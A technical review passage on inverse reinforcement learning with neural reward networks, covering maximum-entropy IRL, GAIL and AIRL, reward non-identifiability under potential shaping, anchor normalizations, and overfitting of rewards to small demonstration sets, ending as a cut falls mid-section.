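# Overfitting, shaping and instability in reward functions learned by neural networks from demonstrations

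## How a reward network is fitted to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from records of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions produced by an expert, and searches for a reward function that explains them. Engineers use it for tasks that people can perform but struggle to write a reward function for. Arora and Doshi give helicopter aerobatics and merging onto a crowded motorway as examples in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

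Since about 2015, many researchers have used neural networks as reward functions. Such a network can fit its demonstrations well and still be useless for training anything new. To see how, one needs to know what the training procedure computes.

### States, actions and rewards in a maze

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) includes an experiment in a small maze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a target. A version of this maze divided into squares is enough to explain all the terms.

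The state s is the square the agent occupies, and an action a is an attempted step north, south, east or west. The dynamics T(s' | s, a) give the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s. Under these dynamics, a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. If it depends only on the state, it is a state-only reward r(s), for instance 1 on the target square and 0 elsewhere; otherwise it is a state-action reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice.

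Fu and colleagues moved the wall in the original maze so that the way around it was on the right instead of the left. The original maze is the source environment, where the expert made the demonstrations, and the altered maze is the target environment, where the learned reward is meant to be reused.

### A noisy expert

Requiring the expert's behaviour to be optimal is not enough to determine a reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Arora and Doshi trace this degenerate solution back to early work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The requirement is also too strict, because people make mistakes, and a single mistake can be enough to rule out every informative reward.

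Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, handles both problems by modelling the expert as noisy. The modelled expert maximizes discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)) ) ]

Here H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of the action choice, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Three equations describe the policy that maximizes this sum:

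Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The soft Q-function, Q, is the value of taking action a now and following the same noisy policy afterwards. The soft value, V, is the value of the state before the agent has picked an action. Its log-sum-exp formula approximates the maximum of Q over actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) notes that V is at least as large as the best Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Soft value iteration starts from any guess for Q and applies the first two equations repeatedly, which converges to the single solution if γ is below 1.

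The difference Q − V is the soft advantage, and by the last equation it equals the log-probability of the action. Suppose the only options in some square are going left, with Q = 2, and going right, with Q = 1. Then V is about 2.31, and the modelled expert goes left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time. The expert can therefore make mistakes, but worse mistakes are less likely. The all-zero reward also no longer fits every set of demonstrations. Under that reward the expert would pick directions at random, and demonstrations that all head for the target are strong evidence against that.

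### The likelihood and its gradient

Write r_θ for a reward network with weights θ, and π_θ for the noisy-optimal policy under that reward. Fitting the network means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The derivation below follows Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The log-likelihood is

L(θ) = E_D[ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ] + constant

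where E_D is an average over the demonstrations and the constant collects the probabilities of the starting state and of the transitions, which do not depend on θ. (Strictly, this is a likelihood only when γ = 1. Otherwise it is a version that gives later actions less weight.)

Now replace log π_θ by Q − V, and then Q by r_θ + γV at the next state. Step t contributes

γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t) + γ^(t+1) V_θ(s_(t+1)) − γ^t V_θ(s_t)

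Each step's middle term cancels the last term of the step after it. Only the value of the starting state survives:

L(θ) = E_D[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − V_θ(s_0) + constant

The fit improves when the total reward along the demonstrations is high relative to the noisy agent's expected reward from the same starting point. Raising the reward everywhere does not improve the fit, because V_θ(s_0) rises too.

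The gradient of the reward sum is easy. For V_θ, differentiating a log-sum-exp weights each action by its own probability, which gives

∇V_θ(s) = E_(π_θ)[ ∇r_θ(s, a) + γ ∇V_θ(s') ]

Substituting this formula into itself, step after step, turns ∇V_θ(s_0) into a sum along the whole path that π_θ would follow. The result is

∇L(θ) = E_D[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − E_(π_θ)[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) ]

This is the reward gradient averaged over the demonstrations, minus the same gradient averaged over the model's own behaviour. Suppose each square in the maze has its own adjustable reward, there is no discounting, and all the demonstrations pass the wall on the left, while π_θ currently does so only 60% of the time. The gradient for the left-hand gap is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its reward goes up. The right-hand gap, which the expert never uses, has gradient −0.4, so its reward goes down. The rewards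 stop changing when the model visits each square as often as the expert did.

The cancellation requires the transitions in the data to follow T. Gleave and Toyer point out that when the dynamics are random, a finite set of demonstrations follows T only approximately.

Random dynamics also invalidate a simplified formula that several deep-learning methods start from, in which the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The formula holds when every action has a certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer show the problem with a gamble that gives a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half. The formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select for a fixed penalty of log 2, so it can predict that a sensible agent will gamble.

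### Why the reward needs a policy to train against

The average over demonstrations can be computed directly from the recordings, but the average over π_θ depends on how a noisy-optimal agent would behave if r_θ were its reward. Finding that behaviour requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which changes whenever θ does.

In a small environment with known dynamics, one can solve for the policy in every training round. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) did this on toy benchmarks in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, they ran the network to get a reward for every state, computed the policy by value iteration, and used the policy and the dynamics to calculate the expected number of visits to each state from the starting state. They then subtracted these counts from the expert's and backpropagated the difference through the network as the error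 signal.

The policy average can't be computed exactly for a robot arm with unknown dynamics, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) estimated it from samples in *Guided Cost Learning*. They ran a current policy q on the robot and weighted each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward, divided by its probability under q, to correct for the difference between q and π_θ. This estimate is poor if q rarely goes where the reward is high, so after each reward update they also improved q against the new reward, without training it to completion. They capped how far the policy could move in one update, which also kept it from overfitting to bad early rewards. With small batches, they also had to mix demonstrations into the policy's samples, because the objective frequently became unbounded without them.

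Nearly every later method keeps this loop:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Change the reward network so that it scores the demonstrations higher and the policy's own behaviour lower.
3. Improve the policy against the changed reward, and start again.

The loop takes little compute because it never solves the reinforcement learning problem in full. But a policy that lags behind the reward may give a wrong estimate of the average over π_θ, which then moves the reward in a wrong direction.

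### Two discriminators

Two widely used methods turn the reward update into a classification problem. They borrow from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. For imitation, the policy is the producer and the demonstrations are the real data. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Training pushes D up on demonstrations and down on the policy's behaviour by maximizing

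E_D[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

where the subscript D again marks an average over demonstrations. The two methods differ in what D may look like and in what they hand to the policy.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL. Its discriminator D can be any network that takes a state and an action and outputs a probability. The policy receives the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is large for pairs that look like the expert's. (Ho and Ermon swap the class labels and use a cost, log D, which is equivalent.) For a fixed policy, the best possible D is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the policy produce the pair. GAIL's goal is to learn a policy, and it uses the discriminator to train that policy. Once the policy matches the expert, the best D is ½ everywhere, so every pair receives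 the same reward, log 2. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, builds the policy into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

Only f is learned. The term π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the program computes and inserts. The policy receives

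log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the entropy bonus, so training the policy solves the noisy expert's problem with f as the reward. Differentiating the classification objective gives (1 − D)∇f on the demonstrations and −D∇f on the policy's samples. These are the two averages in the likelihood gradient, with extra weights of 1 − D and D. Fu and colleagues prove that this update matches the maximum-entropy gradient when the policy is optimal for the current f.

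When AIRL reaches its ideal end point, D is again ½ everywhere, but exp f must now equal the expert's action probabilities, so f still carries information, namely the expert's soft advantage. Kang stresses that this is not yet the expert's reward, since an advantage combines the immediate reward with the value of the next state. Fu and colleagues try to separate the two by writing f as the sum of a reward term g and a potential-shaping term γh(s') − h(s), which cannot alter the optimal policy, and keeping only g.

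### Why learn a reward, and why with a network

Ho and Ermon question the need to learn a reward when the goal is to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, noting that researchers often judge inverse reinforcement learning by the resulting actions anyway. Benchmarks by Fu and colleagues support their doubt. With 50 demonstrations from an expert controller for a simulated four-legged robot, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, against 1,538 for the expert. AIRL did somewhat better than GAIL on another simulated runner, but Fu and colleagues call the overall difference negligible.

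A reward is worth learning because it can be reused when the environment changes. A policy specifies responses to one environment, and in the altered maze the policy that GAIL had learned kept to the old route, which the wall now blocked. "Reach the target" is still the right instruction there, and an agent trained on it would find the new way round. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general argument that even a small change in the dynamics can ruin a policy while leaving the reward as valid as before. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still gives this as a main reason to ask why an expert acts rather than how. However, the argument is about the expert's actual reward, so it applies to a learned reward only if the two are close enough.

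Before reward networks, most methods wrote the reward as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features and learned only the weights. Choosing the features took labour and knowledge of the task. The helicopter work that Arora and Doshi describe used 24 of them, and Finn and colleagues mention a table-tennis system whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. A network can also learn interactions between features, which a weighted sum can express only if someone adds them as features. Wulfmeier and colleagues equalled the best earlier methods on an existing benchmark and beat them on a new one whose true reward depended on such interactions. When they added wider convolutional layers, which combine each square with its neighbours, they no longer needed precomputed spatial features.

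But the hand-picked features had also limited what the reward could be. Finn and colleagues warned that a network's reward can lack the structure that such features impose, and they added regularizers, which are penalties that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ho and Ermon noted that in the extreme case, where any function can serve as the reward, it is easy to overfit a finite set of demonstrations.

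Researchers have offered three main explanations for why reward networks fail. The first is that the demonstrations do not determine the reward, because many rewards, including ones that differ by potential shaping, produce the same behaviour in the source environment and different behaviour elsewhere. The second is that the network memorizes the recorded states and actions instead of learning what makes them good. The third is that training alternates between the reward and the policy, so the reward is only ever fitted against a changing policy and may neither stabilize nor make sense once that policy is gone.

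## The view that demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

Suppose that training succeeds, the expert behaves like the noisy expert in the model, the recordings never run out, and the network can represent any function. An observer could then estimate the expert's policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and the dynamics by counting where each action leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that both estimates converge to the truth as the record grows, provided that every state keeps coming up. They show that even perfect knowledge of the policy and the dynamics leaves one number per state in the reward completely undetermined. More demonstrations from the same environment cannot settle these numbers, because they could only reveal the policy and the dynamics, which the observer already knows.

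If the problems arise because demonstrations leave the reward undetermined, a bigger dataset or a better optimizer won't fix them, and a reward that fits the expert perfectly can still be wrong. This concern predates inverse reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control.

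### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the central theorem in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s' to

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The optimal policy stays the same, whatever Φ is. This change is called potential shaping, and it works because of a cancellation like the one in the likelihood. Along a path s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the added terms sum to

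(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … = −Φ(s_0)

Every path from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the best path is still the best.

If Φ in the maze is minus the number of steps to the target, and there is no discounting, the agent gets an extra 1 for every step closer and loses 1 for every step away. Wandering therefore gains it nothing, and the shortest route is still best. Engineers add terms like this because they can speed up learning, but someone who watches the agent walk to the target cannot tell whether the reward is for being there or for each step in that direction.

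Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without knowledge of the dynamics, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Fu and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning cannot in general distinguish between rewards that differ by shaping, unless one restricts the rewards that the network can learn. But a reward network trains under one particular set of dynamics, where even more rewards fit the demonstrations.

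### Every reward that fits the expert

For the noisy expert, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) equals r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]. Putting the two together and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer knows log π and can compute the expectation from the dynamics, but has no direct information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that the expert's behaviour does not determine V either. If V is replaced with any function v, the formula gives a reward under which the expert's policy is exactly the noisy-optimal one.

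We can check this by trying Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) under the new reward. The soft value of a state is the log-sum-exp of Q over the actions, which is v(s) + log Σ_a π(a | s). This equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. Adding γE[v(s')] to the reward then gives log π(a | s) + v(s), which is Q(s, a). The resulting policy is exp(Q − v), which is π. All three equations for the noisy expert therefore hold, and for γ below 1 they have only one solution.

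Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, a state-action reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, the values v(s). Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the reward has 64 entries and the expert's policy supplies 48 independent numbers, leaving 16 free. One of the 16 is harmless, since adding the same constant to every v(s) only adds a constant to the reward.

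Any two rewards in this set differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] for some Φ. This is potential shaping again (with the sign of Φ reversed), except that the potential of the next state is averaged under the old dynamics. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result in 2002. The result is easiest to prove in small finite environments, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, including the continuous ones that robots have. The ambiguity is not specific to the entropy bonus, because the condition for identifying the reward stays the same if another strongly convex regularizer replaces entropy, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Experts who always take the best action reveal even less about the reward, because their choices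 show which action is best but not by how much.

This also suggests why the problem became more pressing with neural networks. A weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features can express only a few of the functions v(s) − γE[v(s')], so choosing the features rules out most of them. A large network that takes the state and the action as input can express nearly all of them.

### Why the source environment gives no warning

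This ambiguity does not matter as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all the rewards consistent with a noisy expert rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order under the original dynamics and discount factor. This follows from the cancellation above, because shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts.

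A benchmark that trains and tests in one environment therefore cannot distinguish the true reward from any other reward in the set. As expected, AIRL scored about as well as GAIL on such benchmarks.

Ambiguity can explain why a learned reward fails when the dynamics or the discount factor change, but not why a frozen reward fails to train a new policy in the source environment. Every reward in the consistent set has the expert's policy as its noisy optimum there. If the new policy fails in that environment, either reward learning did not find a reward in the set or the new policy's own training went wrong.

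### The reward that AIRL settles on

The free numbers would do little damage if training usually happened to choose good ones. For AIRL, one can work out which ones it chooses. Let f be any function of the state and action. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator exp f / (exp f + π) outputs ½ everywhere. Then exp f = π, and π is by now the expert's policy, so

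f(s, a) = log π(a | s)

In the formula for the consistent rewards, this soft advantage is the case v = 0, in which all states have the same value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats it as the trivial solution. Fitting a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state, then taking the logarithm of its probabilities, gives the same result without adversarial training. So at its ideal end point, AIRL with an unrestricted f has learned nothing about the reward beyond the expert's policy.

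Fu and colleagues call this reward "entangled" with the training environment. In terms of the true reward, it is

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

where both the expectation and V belong to the old dynamics. An action gets a high score because of where it used to lead. Going left at the wall scores well because the gap was on the left, and it still scores well after someone has moved the gap to the right.

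The noisy-optimal policy for the reward log π is π under any dynamics, so an agent retrained on this reward ends up with the old policy. If V = 0 everywhere, the next state adds nothing to Q(s, a), which is then log π(a | s). The log-sum-exp of Q over actions is log 1 = 0, which equals V, so the equations hold whatever the dynamics are.

The full version of AIRL writes f as g + γh(s') − h(s) and keeps only g, in the hope that h will absorb the shaping. Kang shows that this doesn't help if g may depend on the action. With deterministic dynamics, pick any h whatsoever and set

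g(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γh(s') + h(s)

The sum f is then log π in every case, so the discriminator's output is the same for all of these pairs and its training objective does not favor any of them. Fu and colleagues address this by making g depend only on the state, which requires further conditions.

### Swapping two actions

In a small example of the failure, an agent starts in state S. Action a leads to X, where it receives a reward of 1, and action b leads to Y, where it receives 0. The episode ends after either state. The discount factor is 0.9.

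From S, action a is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and action b is worth 0. The noisy expert picks a with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or 0.71. Unrestricted AIRL learns rewards of log 0.71 = −0.34 for a and log 0.29 = −1.24 for b. X and Y each have only one available action, which has probability 1, so the learned reward there is log 1 = 0.

If the actions' destinations are swapped, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X, the true reward makes b worth 0.9 and a worth 0. An agent retrained on the true reward therefore picks b and reaches X 71% of the time. Under the learned reward, a is still worth −0.34 and b is still worth −1.24, so an agent retrained on it picks action a 71% of the time and reaches X only 29% of the time. Without noise the gap is wider, because the agent trained on the learned reward would always pick a and never reach X.

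A reward even worse than the learned one can also fit the demonstrations. The table includes one that assigns value to Y instead of X and still fits because of a bonus on action a.

| Reward | a in S | b in S | X | Y | Reaches X before the swap | Reaches X after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| log π | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Values Y, with a bonus on a | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 1 | 71% | 6% |

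All three rewards make the original demonstrations equally likely. Varying v(X) − v(Y) can produce any behaviour after the swap, from "nearly always X" to "nearly never X", while keeping the reward consistent with the demonstrations.

The values −0.34 and −1.24 still work after the swap if they depend on the next state instead of the action, so that moving to X earns −0.34 and moving to Y earns −1.24, whichever action the agent used. This is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V, and under it the agent correctly picks b 71% of the time after the swap. As the 1999 theorem implies, shaping that depends on the actual next state is safe under new dynamics. The problem arises when the reward depends only on s and a, because the old destination is then built into it. In the source environment, action a always leads to X, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the action or the destination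 earned the −0.34.

Fu and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. In the altered maze, agents retrained on state-action rewards headed for the old route, which the wall now blocked. In the random environments, the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state, but AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. When Fu and colleagues drew new transitions and optimized a policy for the learned reward, the policy did only marginally better than acting at random. That fits the theory, because the old preferences between actions have nothing to do with where the actions now lead. Redrawing every transition is about the harshest change one could make, though, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the effect of milder changes.

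### No guarantee of transfer

Skalse and Abate (2023) conclude in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, within their framework, it is impossible to guarantee transfer to arbitrary dynamics or discount factors.

The framework assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. The true reward may be any function of the state, the action and the next state. The learning algorithm has unlimited data and ends with a reward that explains the expert's policy exactly, but the framework assumes nothing about which such reward it picks. Transfer succeeds only if the learned reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one in the new environment, and a guarantee has to hold for every possible true reward. The result covers perfectly optimal experts and two kinds of noisy expert, including the maximum-entropy kind.

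For the dynamics, the argument uses rewards that differ only in how they divide a fixed average among the possible next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for the first and −1 for the second averages 0, so the expert behaves as if there were no reward. If the odds change to 90 to 10 in favor of the first, the average becomes 0.8. If an outcome never occurs in the source environment, its reward can be anything. In the example above, moving from S to X by action b never occurs in the source environment, but its reward matters after the swap.

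Changing the discount factor causes problems even if the dynamics stay the same, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. Potential terms built with γ₁ cancel only if the agent also discounts with γ₁. If it uses γ₂ instead, each arrival in a state s' leaves an uncancelled reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). Changing the starting state is harmless.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a reward learned under almost the right dynamics would still produce similar policies. Their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations contains pairs at a distance of 1. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the actions make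 no difference. A tiny change can have this effect because it leaves a term that scales with Φ, and the data do not limit the size of Φ. For example, lowering γ from 0.900 to 0.899 leaves 0.001Φ(s'). If Φ reaches a million, this term reaches a thousand and outweighs a true reward of 1.

This is a worst-case result, and one can fairly object that a network would not realistically learn a potential of a million. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards can remove some of the counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition in the environment may have a nonzero reward, no two rewards in the class differ by shaping. They also discuss the case in which the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased toward simple rewards. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and some restrictions are not enough even then.

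So the theorem doesn't show that any particular network will fail. But the objection is a weak defense of unrestricted AIRL, because log π is an ordinary function. In the example its values are −0.34 and −1.24, and with log π as the reward, the agent still goes to the wrong place most of the time.

### Fixing the reward by convention

If demonstrations from one environment cannot determine the free numbers, determining them requires other information. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, can determine it up to a constant. Econometricians have usually assumed instead that part of the reward is already known.

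Economists arrived at the same model independently. In dynamic discrete choice, a framework for estimating people's preferences from their decisions over time, the agent receives a reward plus a random private shock for each option and picks the best option. Kang proves that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the maximum-entropy expert. Economists also have reason to care about transfer, because they want to predict how people will act after a policy changes. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift with the policy, so a pattern that fits past behaviour is not enough to predict behaviour under a new policy.

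Their standard method is to choose one action a₀ in every state, called the anchor action, and treat its reward as known, usually 0. Kang's example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor action is replacing the engine and its cost is specified in the model.

With r(s, a₀) = 0, the formula for the consistent rewards becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀]

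This has the form of a value calculation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives −log π(a₀ | s) at each step. There is one equation for each unknown, and exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Substituting that V into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the idea in a method called GenPQR. Instead of one action's reward, the analyst fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

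Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

The analyst chooses the weights μ and the target g. Putting all the weight on one action makes that action the anchor, while equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. The target can also come from data, such as recorded medical outcomes under standard care. GenPQR first estimates the expert's policy by classification, then solves a linear equation for a Q-function using only regression. It does not train a reward and a policy against each other. In experiments, it recovered the normalized reward more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs a fixed anchor action.

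This makes the estimation problem well posed, but it does not ensure that the resulting reward transfers, as the swapped actions show. Suppose b is the anchor in S. X and Y each have only one action, which must be the anchor there. All three anchors get a reward of 0, so v(X) = v(Y) = 0 and v(S) = 1.24, and the formula gives action a a reward of −0.34 + 1.24 = 0.90. This reward is unique given the anchors, and it explains the expert's behavior perfectly. After the swap, however, an agent trained on it picks a 71% of the time and reaches X 29% of the time, exactly as with log π. The sum-to-zero convention splits the same 0.90 into 0.45 for a and −0.45 for b, and it fails in the same way.

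The mistake was setting the reward in X to 0 when it is 1. With the correct value, the same calculation gives v(X) = 1 and a reward of 0 for a, which is the true reward. An anchor is therefore only as accurate as the analyst's knowledge of the anchored rewards. An analyst can get the cost of a bus engine from the invoice. But a zero anchor must be wrong for tasks like the maze, where the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then have the same reward, so setting one to 0 sets them all to 0, which contradicts the true reward for being at the target.

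Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That holds for behaviour in the source environment, where all consistent rewards rank policies alike, but not under new dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states that comparing policies under the original dynamics and discount factor requires no normalization, while predictions under new ones depend on which normalization the analyst chose. It adds that if the agent doesn't follow the noisy-optimal model, the normalized reward may differ from the agent's actual reward.

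Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion instead of an anchor, and they too describe the result as a canonical representative of the consistent rewards. Choosing a representative gives statisticians a well-defined target, so they can prove how fast an estimate approaches it. But fast convergence to the representative doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to what the expert wanted.

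## The view that the network memorizes the demonstrations

The ambiguity argument assumes unlimited data in which every state keeps recurring, but real datasets are much smaller. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained rewards on one to 100 demonstrations, which covered only a small part of the states the agent could reach. In the second explanation, the problem comes from a combination of this shortage of data, the network's capacity and the form of the training objective. A network with enough capacity can recognize the recorded states. The usual objectives favour a network that does so, because they score a reward by how well it separates the expert's behaviour from other behaviour.

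The two explanations lead to different predictions when only the starting state changes and the dynamics stay the same. Shaping does no harm in this case, so a reward that fits the expert in every state should still work. A memorized reward should fail from a new starting point.

### Ten demonstrations and a lookup table

Suppose that an environment has 1,000 possible trajectories, every action has a certain outcome, and there is no discounting. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The expert has left 10 distinct demonstrations. The crudest reward that can fit them is a lookup table that gives a total of R to each demonstration and 0 to the other 990 trajectories:

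P(a demonstration) = e^R / (10e^R + 990)

P(any other trajectory) = 1 / (10e^R + 990)

| R | Each demonstration | Each other trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0996 | 0.0000045 |

Every increase in R improves the fit, and the probability of each demonstration approaches 0.1 only as R grows without limit. The gradient of the average log-probability with respect to R is the total probability the model gives to the other 990 trajectories. That total is 0.99 at R = 0, 0.40 at R = 5 and 0.0045 at R = 10. It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing R.

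Suppose that the expert likes 100 of the trajectories equally and happened to record 10 of them. The other 90 are just as good, but the table gives them the same low reward as the 900 bad ones, and the probability of each falls from 0.001 to 0.0004 and then to 0.0000045 as R increases. The correct reward is equally high for all 100, so it can give each demonstration a probability of at most 0.01. The lookup table with R = 5 gives each one 0.060, so it scores better on the training objective than the correct reward does.

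New recordings from the same expert would reveal the problem. The table predicts them best at R = 2.4, where the 10 demonstrations together have their true probability of 10%. By R = 5, it predicts them worse than a reward of zero everywhere does.

### What smoothness changes

A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so raising the reward at a demonstrated state also raises it at similar states. Reward networks tend to score single states or state-action pairs, so a route that was not demonstrated but shares most of its states with a demonstration gets most of that demonstration's reward.

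If each demonstration has nine close neighbours that receive 80% of its reward, then at R = 5 each demonstration has a probability of 0.020, each neighbour 0.0075, and each of the remaining 900 trajectories 0.00014. The network has generalized to the neighbours, whose probability has risen from 0.001. But the remaining trajectories are less probable than under the lookup table, because the probabilities must sum to one and the neighbours now take a larger share. The network has learned something about the task if the neighbours are the 90 unrecorded expert trajectories, but if those trajectories lie elsewhere, smoothness has made them less probable. Raising R to 10 also lowers the probability of each neighbour, to 0.0061.

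The learned reward therefore depends heavily on which states count as similar. The network starts from similarity in its inputs, such as joint angles or pixel values, which may have little to do with the task. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a reward trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to states with modelling clay, even if the two objects play the same role.

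Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured how a discriminator's output changes with distance from the expert's data in Adversarial Motion Priors, a method that trains simulated humanoids to imitate recorded motion. The score fell with distance on average, but noisily and with a large spread. They attribute this to the discriminator learning to distinguish the expert only from the current policy, so that it is accurate where those two have been and often arbitrary elsewhere.

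The reward can also be too flat to learn from. Diwan and colleagues cite a theorem by Arjovsky and Bottou that if the two sets of samples do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists whose output is constant around each set. A policy that moves slightly closer to the expert then gets no extra reward. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) shows a similar pattern in a toy task with a one-dimensional state. The adversarial reward fell steeply just outside the expert's data, while a reward based on a diffusion model, a type of generative network, sloped more gently.

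### A bound on overfitting

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound in which capacity and data play their usual roles. A learner sees N state-action pairs from an expert who always takes the best action. It fits a reward using a discount factor γ̂, which may be lower than the expert's own γ₀. The loss is how much true value the resulting policy gives up compared with the expert, in the state where it gives up most. With probability at least 1 − δ,

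loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] · √( log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of different policies that some reward makes optimal under γ̂. The first term measures overfitting. It grows with |Π|, the measure of capacity, and halves with four times as much data. A short-sighted agent has fewer possible optimal policies, so lowering γ̂ reduces the first term but increases the second. This explains why a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results when data are scarce, and experiments on four tasks support the analysis.

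The theorem shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. If both discount factors are 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless N is more than 20,000 times the logarithm. |Π| counts policies in a finite environment, not the weights of a network, so an engineer cannot use the bound to predict whether a given network will memorize a given dataset.

### Four demonstrations of a point mass

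Szot and colleagues ran the most direct test of memorization. In it, a point on a plane has to reach a goal at the centre within five steps. The four demonstrations start from the four corners and together form an X. The reward network is small, with one hidden layer of 128 units.

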